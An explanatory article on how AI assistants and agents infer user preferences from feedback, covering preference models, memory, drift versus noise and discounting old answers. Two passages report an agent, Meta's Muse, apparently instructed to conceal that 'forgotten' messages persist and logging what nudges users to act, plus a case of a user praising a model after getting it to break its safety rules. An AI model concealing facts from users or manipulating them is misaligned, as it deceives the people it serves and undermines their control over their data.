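# Learning users' preferences from ongoing feedback, and how asking changes the answers

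## How an AI system learns preferences from its users' feedback

An AI system learns preferences from user feedback by estimating what a person favours and revising that estimate as the person answers questions, rates results, makes corrections or keeps using the system. Recommender systems have long done this with clicks and ratings. Chat assistants do it too, and so do agents, which act for a user by sending messages or buying things. Both can also ask the user directly. In a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, a Meta agent that remembers preferences across sessions, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers worldwide could now use dots, personal assistants that "learn what matters to you".

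The word "preference" has three meanings here. A user's latent preference is what the user favours at a given time, and nobody can observe it directly. A stated preference is what the user reports when asked, through an answer, a rating or a choice between options. The inferred preference is the system's current estimate of the latent preference. Elicitation is any procedure that gets the user to report a preference.

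Suppose an assistant sends a reader a news digest every morning and asks once a week whether the items should be longer or shorter. The reader's actual taste for length is the latent preference. The reader's answer, such as "Longer, please", is a stated preference. The assistant's estimate of the reader's taste, say 120 words an item, is the inferred preference, and it is the only one of the three the assistant can act on.

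### The cycle

1. The assistant acts on its current estimate and sends items of 120 words.
2. It gathers feedback. It puts the weekly question, or it observes that the user skipped the last four items.
3. It updates the estimate. An answer of "shorter" might move 120 words to 100.
4. It acts again, with items of 100 words.

The user's next answer is a reaction to 100-word items, so the assistant's earlier guess partly determines the data it collects next.

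*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this cycle for agents that ask before acting and accept corrections afterwards. In each round, the user has a hidden preference state and gives an instruction. The agent keeps an estimate of that state in memory and chooses an action based on the instruction, the memory and whatever it can observe. Feedback then changes the memory for the next round. An action counts as one error if it differs from the best action under the user's true preferences, and the goal is to keep the total low. Researchers can count these errors only with simulated users, whose preferences they specified themselves. For real users, a designer has to judge the agent's estimate by the same sort of feedback that produced it.

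### What each form of feedback reveals

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, as when they rate something or answer a question. A system reads implicit feedback from behaviour: edits, rephrased requests, time spent. The digest could collect any of these:

| Feedback | In the digest | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | The user sees a long and a short version and picks one | Which of the two the user ranks higher | Whether the user likes either |
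| Rating | The user gives today's issue 7 out of 10 | A level to set beside other issues | What a 7 means to this user, and what to change |
| Answer to a question | "Shorter, please" | The direction of change | How much shorter, and for how long |
| Thumb | The user taps up or down | A single verdict on the whole | Which feature earned it |
| Edit | The user cuts an item to two lines before forwarding it | A version the user found better for that purpose | Which of the changes mattered |
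| Sign of dissatisfaction | The user complains, or asks for the same story again in other words | Something fell short | What it was, and whether length had anything to do with it |

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats most of this feedback as a choice from a set of options. The option the user picks probably has a higher reward (a number for how good the outcome is to the user) than the others. To interpret the choice, the system needs to know the set of options and how each one translates into something the system could do. A pairwise choice provides both directly. With a robot's off switch, the person can press it, which translates into the robot stopping there, or leave it alone, which translates into the robot carrying out the rest of its plan. A press is therefore evidence that the person prefers stopping to whatever the robot was going to do next,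 and muting the digest can be interpreted the same way.

Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. On that account, a thumbs-down on a 120-word item means that the user would have preferred the item they expected, so a user accustomed to worse digests might give the same item a thumbs-up.

The weakness of this approach is that when nobody lists the user's options, the system has to assume them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred preferences wrong. For example, a user who reads only the top item on Monday may have had two minutes before a train, enough time to read one item or none. An assistant that assumes the user could have read all ten would then conclude far too much about the user's interest in the other nine.

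Edits have a similar problem, because the same edit can fit several preferences. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, point out that users rarely compare pairs of outputs, because an assistant usually gives only one, but they routinely revise drafts. In one example, an assistant summarises an article about farming in one paragraph, and the user breaks it into three dashed points with fewer words. The assistant is penalised according to how much the revision differs from its draft, and it tries to reduce the total penalty over time by inferring the preference behind the edits. But this edit fits a preference for bullet points about as well as a preference for brevity, and it also fits a user with no particular preference who needed text for a slide.

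### How much feedback arrives

Only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and those who do often hold extreme opinions, according to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Their method instead trains a model on signs of dissatisfaction, which are easier to find. They use the WildFeedback dataset, which contains 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4 labelled 10,632 of these (12%) as showing dissatisfaction and 4,478 (5%) as showing satisfaction, while roughly five in six received neither label. It used a rubric it had derived from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, so the counts depend on a model's interpretation of what users typed.

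That ratio doesn't hold everywhere. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups in ChatGPT were more than four times as frequent as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of research. An automated classifier labeled those follow-ups too. The ratio reached seven to one in conversations where people were expressing themselves and was lowest for technical help and multimedia. Better models may explain some of the gap between the two sources, and the two classifiers may separate positive from negative differently. WildFeedback is good evidence that complaints can far outnumber praise, but a designer would be unwise to assume the same of another product without counting.

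A plentiful signal can also mean something other than approval. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compares chatbot responses produced with different implicit signals. Using whether the user replied as the signal led to the highest share of controversial messages, possibly because people answer provocation. A signal that combined joy in the user's reply with the reply's length cut that share from 17% in the baseline to 8.5%. Praise can be unreliable too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case of a user responding positively after getting a model to break its own safety rules. It also reports mixed results from training on the negative feedback in real conversations.

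### From choices to numbers

To act on a choice, a system has to turn it into a number. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a utility, written u, for how much the user favours it, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the utilities are equal, the user has a 50% chance of picking A. If A's utility is higher by 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 is about 0.70, so the user picks A about 70% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%.

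*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model allows for a noisy or unreliable rater. If a reader's utility for long items exceeds their utility for short ones by 0.85, the model predicts about seven answers of "longer" and three of "shorter" over ten weekly questions, even though the reader's taste never changes.

However many choices the assistant collects, they can't show whether the reader enjoys both versions or dislikes both, because adding the same amount to both utilities leaves the formula's result unchanged. Choices also can't distinguish a mild preference reported carefully from a strong one reported carelessly. The version of the formula that Jeon and colleagues use multiplies the gap between the utilities by a coefficient for how reliably the person picks the better option. A gap of 0.85 with a coefficient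 of 1 therefore gives the same 70% probability as a gap of 1.7 with a coefficient of 0.5.

The assistant can use the same formula with Bayes' rule to calculate how far each answer should move its estimate. Suppose it starts with even odds on two hypotheses: the reader favours long items by 0.85, or short items by 0.85. One answer of "longer" raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 70%, a second raises it to 84%, and a third to 93%. If the reader then answers "shorter", it drops back to 84%. This calculation assumes that all four answers reflect one unchanging taste, so the 84% is wrong if the reader's taste shifted in week four.

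Different types of feedback need different methods to turn them into a numerical reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fit ratings directly, by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and given scores, and fit comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. They treat a correction as a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original, and a demonstration as one in which the demonstrated behaviour is preferred to random behaviour. Across ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving, several types of feedback performed competitively, and descriptions of what is good or bad about a type of situation generally performed best. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, sometimes with noise added, so the results indicate how useful each type could be if raters reported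 faithfully. People may well report less faithfully, in ways that differ between types of feedback.

### Where the estimate is stored

An AI system can store what it learns in a separate memory for each user, usually as plain text. Liang and colleagues' agent keeps short notes. It revises its note about Coke if the user says Sprite is now their favourite drink, but leaves its notes unchanged if the user says "Thank you".

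Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, does this on a larger scale. Each user has an isolated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse updates its files on a user every hour, analyses the day's conversations every night, and has instructions to infer goals the user has never stated. One sample entry reads: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." This entry records what gets the user to act, which may differ from what the user prefers.

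An advantage of a text memory is that its owner can read it. Muse users can open and export their files and tell the agent to forget things, but TIME found that the original message may stay in the chat and that Muse is instructed not to mention this.

A system can also store what it learns in a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements instead of a hand-written definition of success. People compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs so that the observed choices are as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. They then adjust the main model to produce outputs that score higher, gather comparisons of the new outputs, and repeat. The people comparing are often paid annotators, but a company can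 also train on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Standard RLHF uses one reward model for everybody. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to assuming everyone has the same preferences. Suppose half of the digest's readers favour long items by a gap of 2 and the other half favour short ones by the same gap. Their pooled choices split evenly, so the best-fitting gap is zero, and the reward model scores long and short items the same even though every reader prefers one or the other.

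Nam and colleagues combine the two kinds of storage. They train one model to write a short text summary of each user, and a reward model that uses the summary to score outputs. This improved the reward model's accuracy by 11–77% over a standard Bradley-Terry model. When GPT-4o was given such summaries, its responses won 72% of comparisons, against 28% for the default version. Text is also much easier to revise, since an agent can change a note after one remark. Methods that fine-tune a model offline, according to Liang and colleagues, need a lot of past data and can take substantial resources to update when preferences change.

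### What an answer depends on

The Bradley-Terry formula has room for a latent preference and for noise. A real answer depends on more than that. In words, the report a user gives depends on the latent preference, the question, the context, the user's aims in answering, and noise. In symbols, for week t:

Rₜ = f(Lₜ, Qₜ, Cₜ, Aₜ, εₜ)

"Are the items too long?" and "Would you like more detail?" are different values of Q, and the same reader might well say yes to both. C might be using a phone on a crowded bus. A is the reader's goal in answering, which could be to report honestly, to make the question go away, or to get rid of the sports section by claiming to want less of everything. ε covers accidental taps and any other variation without a pattern.

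Tastes also move. The next latent preference depends on the present one, on outside events, on the questions asked and on the outputs shown:

Lₜ₊₁ = g(Lₜ, Eₜ, Qₜ, Oₜ)

E might be a new job with an hour's train ride, which leaves time to read. Q is included because a weekly question about length could lead a reader to start noticing it. O is included because 300 words may feel like a lot after six months of 80-word items.

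Nobody has fitted f or g. The equations list what could matter, and some of the effects may be tiny or absent for a given user, but they still show what the usual methods leave out. Fitting Bradley-Terry to past choices drops Q, C and A from the first equation and holds L fixed in the second. Liang and colleagues let L change, but in their analysis it switches at certain points regardless of what the agent does, so Q and O don't affect it.

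Q appears in both equations, so one question can change both this week's answer and next week's taste, but the assistant receives only the answers. O depends on the assistant's estimate, because the assistant uses that estimate to set the length of the items. A wrong estimate could therefore become more accurate over time by shifting the reader's taste toward it. If a reader says "shorter" after a month of saying "longer", a change in any of these terms could have produced the new answer.

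## What a changed answer can mean

The reader's switch from "longer" to "shorter" has four possible explanations, each involving a change in a different part of the first equation above, Rₜ = f(Lₜ, Qₜ, Cₜ, Aₜ, εₜ).

- Preference drift (L). The reader has gone off long items and would now pick short ones even in the old circumstances.
- Noise (ε). The reader leans the same way as before, but this answer came out differently because of a slip of the thumb, a lapse of attention or a choice too close to call.
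- Dependence on context (C). The reader's preference comes with conditions, and different conditions hold today. Long items suit the train and short ones suit the queue at the bank.
- A change in the measuring instrument (Q, or f itself). The question, the options or the scale is different, or the reader has started to use the same scale in a new way, so the same taste produces a different report.

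The user's aim in answering (A) can also come and go between occasions, so it's simplest to count it as part of the context.

How the assistant should respond to a changed answer depends on the explanation. It should replace its estimate if the user's preference has drifted, but barely adjust it if the change is noise. If the answer depends on context, the assistant needs two estimates and a way to tell which one applies. If the instrument has changed, it needs to work out how new answers translate into old ones.

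### Three hard cases

Someone might prefer tea when sleepy and coffee otherwise. An assistant that orders their drinks gets the answer "coffee" on most days and "tea" on a few. If the latent preference is the drink they favour at that moment, it changes several times a week. It is more useful to treat the whole rule as the latent preference, which never changes.

Now suppose a baby arrives and the person is sleepy every day for four months. Every answer is "tea", as it would be after drift, and an assistant that records a new taste for tea gets the order right every time. The mistake becomes apparent only when the baby starts sleeping through the night and the assistant keeps choosing tea.

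An answer given when tired may reflect a preference that depends on context, or it may be noise. A reader who taps "shorter" at 11 p.m. may want less to read when tired, in which case the assistant has learned something about late evenings, or may have tapped whichever button was nearest. The assistant could find out by sending short items on some late evenings and long ones on others, and checking which the reader finishes. But if the question is about tomorrow morning's digest, even a sincere answer describes the wrong occasion, because the reader will be wide awake by then.

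A reworded rating scale seems easier to account for, because the company knows when it changed the labels. If the label for five stars changes from "superb film" to "loved it" on Wednesday, people who love films they consider bad will give more fives from then on. It's harder when users change how they use the same labels. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, points out that someone who once gave three stars to express a neutral opinion may later give three stars to express dissatisfaction. Because the log contains a three both times, the change in opinion can go unnoticed.

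### One digest, four explanations

Suppose the news assistant now asks about length after every issue and collects 30 answers a month. In the first month, 21 answers are "longer" (70%), and in the second month, 15 (50%).

Drift fits. In Bradley-Terry terms, the reader's gap in favour of long items fell from 0.85 to zero.

Noise can also change the answers. If a reader has a steady 60% chance of saying "longer", their counts for two months will differ by at least six about 15% of the time. An assistant that tracked 20 such preferences for each user would see about three swings of this size per user every month, even if nobody's taste changed.

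Suppose the reader says "longer" 80% of the time on the train and 30% of the time at home. If 80% of the first month's answers came from the train, the overall share of "longer" answers is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If the reader worked from home more in the second month and only 40% of answers came from the train, the share falls to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, even though the reader's preferences haven't changed.

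The instrument could have changed even if nobody reworded the question, because "longer" means longer than the items the reader is getting now. Suppose the items ran to 100 words in the first month, and the assistant responded to the requests for longer ones by raising the length to 130. A reader whose ideal had always been 130 words would mostly say "longer" in the first month and say it half the time in the second. If so, the fall to 50% is a sign of success, and an assistant that concluded the reader no longer liked long items might cut them back to 100.

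More answers would help rule out only one of these explanations, noise. If the assistant had 300 answers a month and the share still fell from 70% to 50%, noise would be a very poor explanation, but the other three would fit as well as before. Even ruling out noise would require the 300 answers to be independent of each other. Koren found that the ratings a Netflix user gives on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of the user's mood, because the ratings influence each other, or because somebody else in the household is giving them. Asking ten times a day therefore provides less information than it appears to.

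To separate the explanations, the assistant needs data of other kinds:

| Explanation | What to collect | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same question again after a few minutes or days | Reversals are about as common over a short gap as over a month |
| Context | The time, place and device for each answer | The fall disappears when train answers are compared with train answers |
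| Instrument | Answers to the old question about a 100-word item, on a random half of occasions | The old version still gets 70% |
| Drift | All of the above, and a repeat some weeks later | The fall remains in the same context, with the old question, and exceeds the short-gap reversals |

Drift is the explanation left when the others have failed, so the assistant can mistake the effect of anything it did not record for drift. For example, the tea drinker's assistant does not record sleepiness, so it could mistake a change caused by sleepiness for drift.

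An easier option is to let the user explain. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests language models on generated conversation histories in which a user's preferences change. The models often failed to infer a change even when given every relevant conversation. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points in one comparison and 11 in another, and a paraphrase that never named the new preference worked nearly as well. However, these users were simulated and their statements were guaranteed to be true, while a real user may not know why their answers changed.

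*PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that draws on real people's activity histories, treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible sign that the user wants something different. This rule of thumb is a reasonable way to filter out slips, because repetition is good evidence against noise. It is much weaker evidence for drift, since the new parent asks for tea every day and a reworded question changes the answers for as long as the new wording lasts.

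### How often people contradict themselves

A reversal is easier to interpret if we know how often people change their answers over a short time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a small baseline for chat assistants. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

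A fixed taste with ordinary noise would produce numbers like these. If a user picks one option with probability p each time, independently, the chance of the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². For the reader with a steady 70% lean towards long items, that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. To reach 68%, the lean has to be 80%. So someone with a fixed taste who prefers one response four times out of five would still contradict themselves about a third of the time. The calculation ignores verdicts of "about the same", and ten people is a tiny sample, but an assistant that treated each reversal as a change of taste would be wrong very often.

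In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions many more times. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs were the same in every session. The researchers analysed only participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in another.

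Stability is the share of occasions on which a person chose their usual patient in a repeated pair. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, it was about 99% or higher. On the three divisive pairs in the larger study, it was between 86% and 88%, and only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Accidental selections probably explain little of this instability. The larger study had a confirmation window, and participants went back to change their choice in fewer than 2% of trials. On the divisive pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer. For one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual choices.

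Boerstler and colleagues also considered indifference. Someone who regards two patients as equally deserving may choose differently on different days, even though their standards and preference haven't changed.

For anyone building an assistant, the most useful part of the study is a check on its method. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session and measured how often two models would choose the same patient. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. The researchers then ran the same procedure on simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule (longest wait first, then most elderly dependents, and so on), and these models agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency therefore arises even when a person's rule stays the same, because 60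 answers are not enough to identify the rule precisely. An assistant that refits its estimate each month will likewise detect changes in a user's preferences that are due only to a different sample of answers.

Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. Some may, but the simulated participants made no errors. A person with fixed priorities who made occasional errors would also have scored below 88.6%, so the gap doesn't establish such a change.

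### The larger kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions. Of these, 132 completed all five. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each contained 60 comparisons between two patients described by eight facts, such as the number of child dependents and the chance of rejecting the transplant. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

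The researchers made some of the six pairs harder than others. In the easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. This instability can't exceed 50%, because the usual choice is whichever one a person made more often. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would average about 34%, so 20% is more than half the rate expected from random choice.

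Instability rose with difficulty, which the researchers estimated for each person from their choices on the other pairs. It was also higher among people who weighed more facts, and slightly higher among those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it is associated with how people deliberate. But the link with difficulty doesn't prove this, since the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes only a fixed taste and random noise, also predicts more reversals on close calls.

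The time between sessions is a better test, since noise should cause as many disagreements after two days as after eight. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and found that agreement between two models of the same person fell weakly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). This is some evidence that preferences really changed, though not by much for the average participant.

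People varied widely around the average. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how stable their repeated answers were, and how stable their fitted models were from one session to the next.

| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
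| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, starting from a more complicated approach |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weighed many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

People who were unstable on both measures were harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for them than for people who were stable on both. When they trained a language model (GPT-2) on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this follows from how the groups were formed, since a person who answers the same question differently on different days is bound to be hard to predict.

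The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on the later ones. For people unstable on both measures, the error rate rose with the number of questions answered since training. The increase was clear for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions and just missed statistical significance for the second. A constant level of noise would have kept the error rate high but flat, so something about these people was changing. It could have been their priorities or their attention, since answers become harder to predict when people stop trying.

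### A changed mind or a tired one

Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which it was, and the same uncertainty applies to participants whose answers were stable but who used fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been mentally tired and cut corners by looking only at the fact they cared about most, or they may have worked out what they cared about after a few hundred decisions. (Psychologists have found that people often construct preferences while answering.) If they were tired, a designer would probably want to use the early answers, made when people considered everything on the screen. If they had worked out their view, the later answers are better. Whether it is legitimate to follow either change is a separate dispute.

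Suppose a participant now decides entirely on life years gained. More comparisons wouldn't show whether they are tired or have become convinced that only life years matter, because in either case they will pick the patient who gains more years in every pair.

A session took about 22 minutes, and tiredness from one would have worn off well before the next, so the fatigue explanation works only if people grew bored with the task itself. That is quite plausible in a paid survey with 60 kidney decisions per session.

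Unstable answers are similarly ambiguous. The person may not have formed a view yet, in which case the assistant should keep asking. Or they may think each case deserves fresh thought, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest aligning the AI with the person's current preferences and pointing out the inconsistencies to them.

The researchers' remedy is to collect reasons as well as choices, but their own data suggest that reasons should also be interpreted with care. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, and those with stable answers tended to name more facts than their choices reflected. They may have stopped using facts they still believed in, which would support fatigue as an explanation, or people may list whatever sounds relevant when a researcher asks.

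The study covered little more than a week, and its participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions. Users of a real assistant may reverse their answers more often or less often, but reversals are hard to interpret whatever the subject. For example, a user who starts accepting every draft an assistant writes may have come to like the drafts, or may have given up on correcting them.

### Asking whether an old answer still holds

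Another approach is to show people what they said before and ask if they still agree. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this after almost two years. In 2023, participants in an earlier study, PRISM, wrote a few sentences on how they would instruct an AI model to behave. In September 2025, the researchers showed 530 of them their own text.

Of the 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences, even though their experience of AI had changed a lot. The share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The researchers then invited everyone to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 (47%) did.

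At least 206 people must therefore have said their old answer still held and then edited it. The two responses are compatible. Some edits only corrected spelling or phrasing, while others softened a rule with an exception, dropped a rule or added a demand for sources. The average edit changed 121 characters, roughly a sentence. But with the same people on the same day, a designer who asked only whether they still agreed with their old answers would report 8% drift over two years, while one who counted edits would report 47%.

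Kirk and colleagues also sorted the wishes into 20 themes and compared how many people mentioned each one in the two years. Only the wish for personally tailored guidance grew significantly, from 42.2% of people to 49.8%.

This is decent evidence that people's general wishes for AI are fairly stable. It probably overstates the stability somewhat, because the researchers showed people their old answers before asking for new ones, and agreeing takes less effort than rewriting. Someone starting from a blank page might have written something quite different. General wishes can also stay the same while specific tastes change. For example, a person can want "concise and honest" answers in both years but mean 300 words in one and 80 in the other.

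In the same experiment, people's apparent preferences depended on how they were measured, even with no time for drift. Participants talked with four AI models side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. Ratings and rankings matched behaviour even less well. The model a person favoured was the one they wrote to first, or wrote to most, in roughly 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. A company that switched from star ratings to rankings, or from either to engagement, would therefore record a new favourite for many users even if their preferences had not changed.

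### The Netflix jump of 2004

The best-known puzzle of this kind comes from film ratings. Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for a public competition. About half a million customers had given them to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In early 2004 the average rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6.

Koren considered three explanations. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films they would like, through better recommendations or a better interface. People might have begun to give higher ratings in general, for example because Netflix had changed the labels on the stars from a judgement of quality ("superb movie") to a personal reaction ("loved it"). Or the customers who joined from 2004 on might have been less demanding than the early adopters.

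None of the three requires anyone's taste to change. In the first, people are rating different films, in the second, the rating instrument is different, and in the third, different people are giving the ratings.

Koren ruled out newcomers as the explanation by looking only at customers who had been rating films since before 2003, whose ratings also jumped. To compare the other two explanations, Koren used a model that splits each predicted rating into two parts. One part, the baseline, reflects how generous the user is and how well liked the film is. In one example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe, a critical viewer, gives 0.3 less than average, so the baseline for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. The other part, the interaction, measures how well the film suits that user.

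Better matching should raise the interaction, and a general shift in how people use the stars should raise the baseline. The interaction climbed steadily from early 2004 onwards, while the baseline made a single jump at about the same time. So Netflix probably got better at matching, and something else in early 2004 also raised ratings generally. The change of labels was only a guess, and Koren left the cause open because finding it would take information about what the company did that year, possibly just the date on which someone edited the rating page.

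Koren could distinguish a good film from a week in which someone rated generously because each film had ratings from many people and each person had rated many films. An assistant with one user and one question about length can't make this comparison.

Koren also used the ratings to compare slow changes in a user's generosity with changes that last only a day. A baseline that let only the films' popularity vary over time had a typical prediction error of 0.977 stars. Letting each user's generosity rise or fall gradually over the years reduced the error to 0.973. Adding a separate adjustment for each user on each day reduced it further to 0.961, an improvement about three times as large.

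## Keeping the estimate current

Koren could look back over six years of ratings. An assistant has to decide after each new answer how much the old ones still count. If it counts them too heavily, it keeps serving a taste the user has lost, and if it counts them too lightly, it chases noise. There are five main methods:

- A sliding window uses only the most recent answers, say the last 20.
- Exponential discounting uses every answer but cuts the weight of each one by a fixed fraction whenever a new answer arrives.
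- Change detection weighs all answers equally until the recent ones look too different from the rest, then discards the old ones.
- Selective updating learns only from the new interactions that seem to reveal something the system didn't already know about the user.
- Overwriting replaces a written note, such as "prefers long items", when the user says something that contradicts it.

All five trade drift against noise, and a change of context or wording can fool any of them.

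### The cost of forgetting

Suppose the news assistant asks about length after every daily issue. The reader's true rate of answering "longer" has been 70% for a long time, then one day drops to 30%. The assistant sends long items when its estimate of the rate is above 50% and short ones when it is below.

With exponential discounting, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it has a weight of γ (gamma, a number between 0 and 1), the one before that γ², and so on. Over a long history the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the latest answer makes up a share 1 − γ of the estimate. Counting "longer" as 1 and "shorter" as 0, the assistant can update with one line of arithmetic:

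new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest answer

After n answers from the changed reader, the answers from before the change still hold a share γⁿ of the weight. On average, the estimate is then

0.7 × γⁿ + 0.3 × (1 − γⁿ) = 0.3 + 0.4 × γⁿ

This falls below 0.5 once γⁿ is less than 0.5. That takes 7 answers with γ = 0.9 (0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48) and 35 with γ = 0.98.

The faster setting is noisier. A single answer from this reader has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, both before and after the change. Averaging independent answers multiplies that variance by the sum of their squared shares, which here is

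(1 − γ)² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

For γ = 0.9, the variance of the estimate is 0.21 × 0.1/1.9 = 0.011. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 10.5 percentage points. For γ = 0.98, the standard error is 4.6 points.

A sliding window of w answers has a standard error of √(0.21/w), and its average estimate falls below 50% when more than half the window comes from after the change. Choosing windows with the same standard errors allows a direct comparison:

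| Method | Answers needed to fall below 50% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.9 | 7 | 10.5 points |
| Window of 19 answers | 10 | 10.5 points |
| Discount of 0.98 | 35 | 4.6 points |
| Window of 99 answers | 50 | 4.6 points |

For the same amount of noise, discounting crosses the halfway line sooner because it puts most weight on the newest answers. But the window eliminates the influence of old answers sooner. After 19 answers, it contains none from before the change, while a discount of 0.9 still gives them 14% of the weight.

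Which discount is better depends on how often the reader's taste changes. After each flip from 70% to 30%, the assistant chooses the wrong length for about 28 more days with 0.98 than with 0.9. But while the taste is stable, noise puts the estimate on the wrong side of 50% on about 3.5% of days with 0.9, and almost never with 0.98. The two discounts lead to the same number of wrong days when the flips are roughly 800 days apart. So 0.9 is better for a reader whose taste flips every year, and 0.98 for one whose taste flips every five years, but the assistant doesn't know which kind of reader it has.

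Change detection tries to avoid the choice by keeping a long memory until the answers seem to have changed, then dropping it. Suppose the assistant checks answers in batches of ten and discards everything older whenever a batch contains four or fewer "longer" answers. A batch from the changed reader has an 85% chance of triggering this, compared with 5% for the unchanged reader, or one false alarm about every seven months. The method works less well on small or gradual changes. If the rate falls only to 60%, a batch has a 17% chance of raising the alarm, so the change will typically go unnoticed for about two months.

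Forgetting can also make the assistant lose preferences the user still has, which this arithmetic leaves out. The new parent who asked for tea every day for four months still prefers coffee when rested. With a discount of 0.9, the earlier requests for coffee would by then hold less than 0.001% of the weight, and the assistant would have to learn that preference again.

### Discounting the data that trains a model

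The same idea works for a language model's training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, where someone preferred one to the other, without building a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since DPO training began, and fits these rewards to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Ordinary DPO gives a choice from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, so if people have changed their minds, the old choices act like wrong labels.

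Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the rewards in Bradley-Terry depend on time and add a discount to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. If T is the present and t is when somebody made a choice, the loss is

− Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(preferred response over the other)

where the sum runs over all recorded choices. In several of their experiments, the data cover 100 time steps and γ is 0.95. A choice from the latest step has full weight, one from 14 steps earlier has about half, and one from the first step has 0.6%.

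Son and colleagues split the model's error into a learning term, which comes from having limited data, and a tracking term, which comes from using data that reflect old preferences. These correspond to the standard error and the delay in the digest example. For a simplified class of models, they prove a bound on the total error when

1 − γ = √(B / (d × T))

Here B is an upper limit on how far the true preferences move in total, d is the number of parameters that describe them, and T is the number of time steps. If preferences move four times as far over the same period, 1 − γ should double, so a discount of 0.95 should become 0.90. The designer has to know B in advance.

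The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the bounds for standard methods that assume fixed preferences shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data when preferences change, compared with four times as much when they are fixed.

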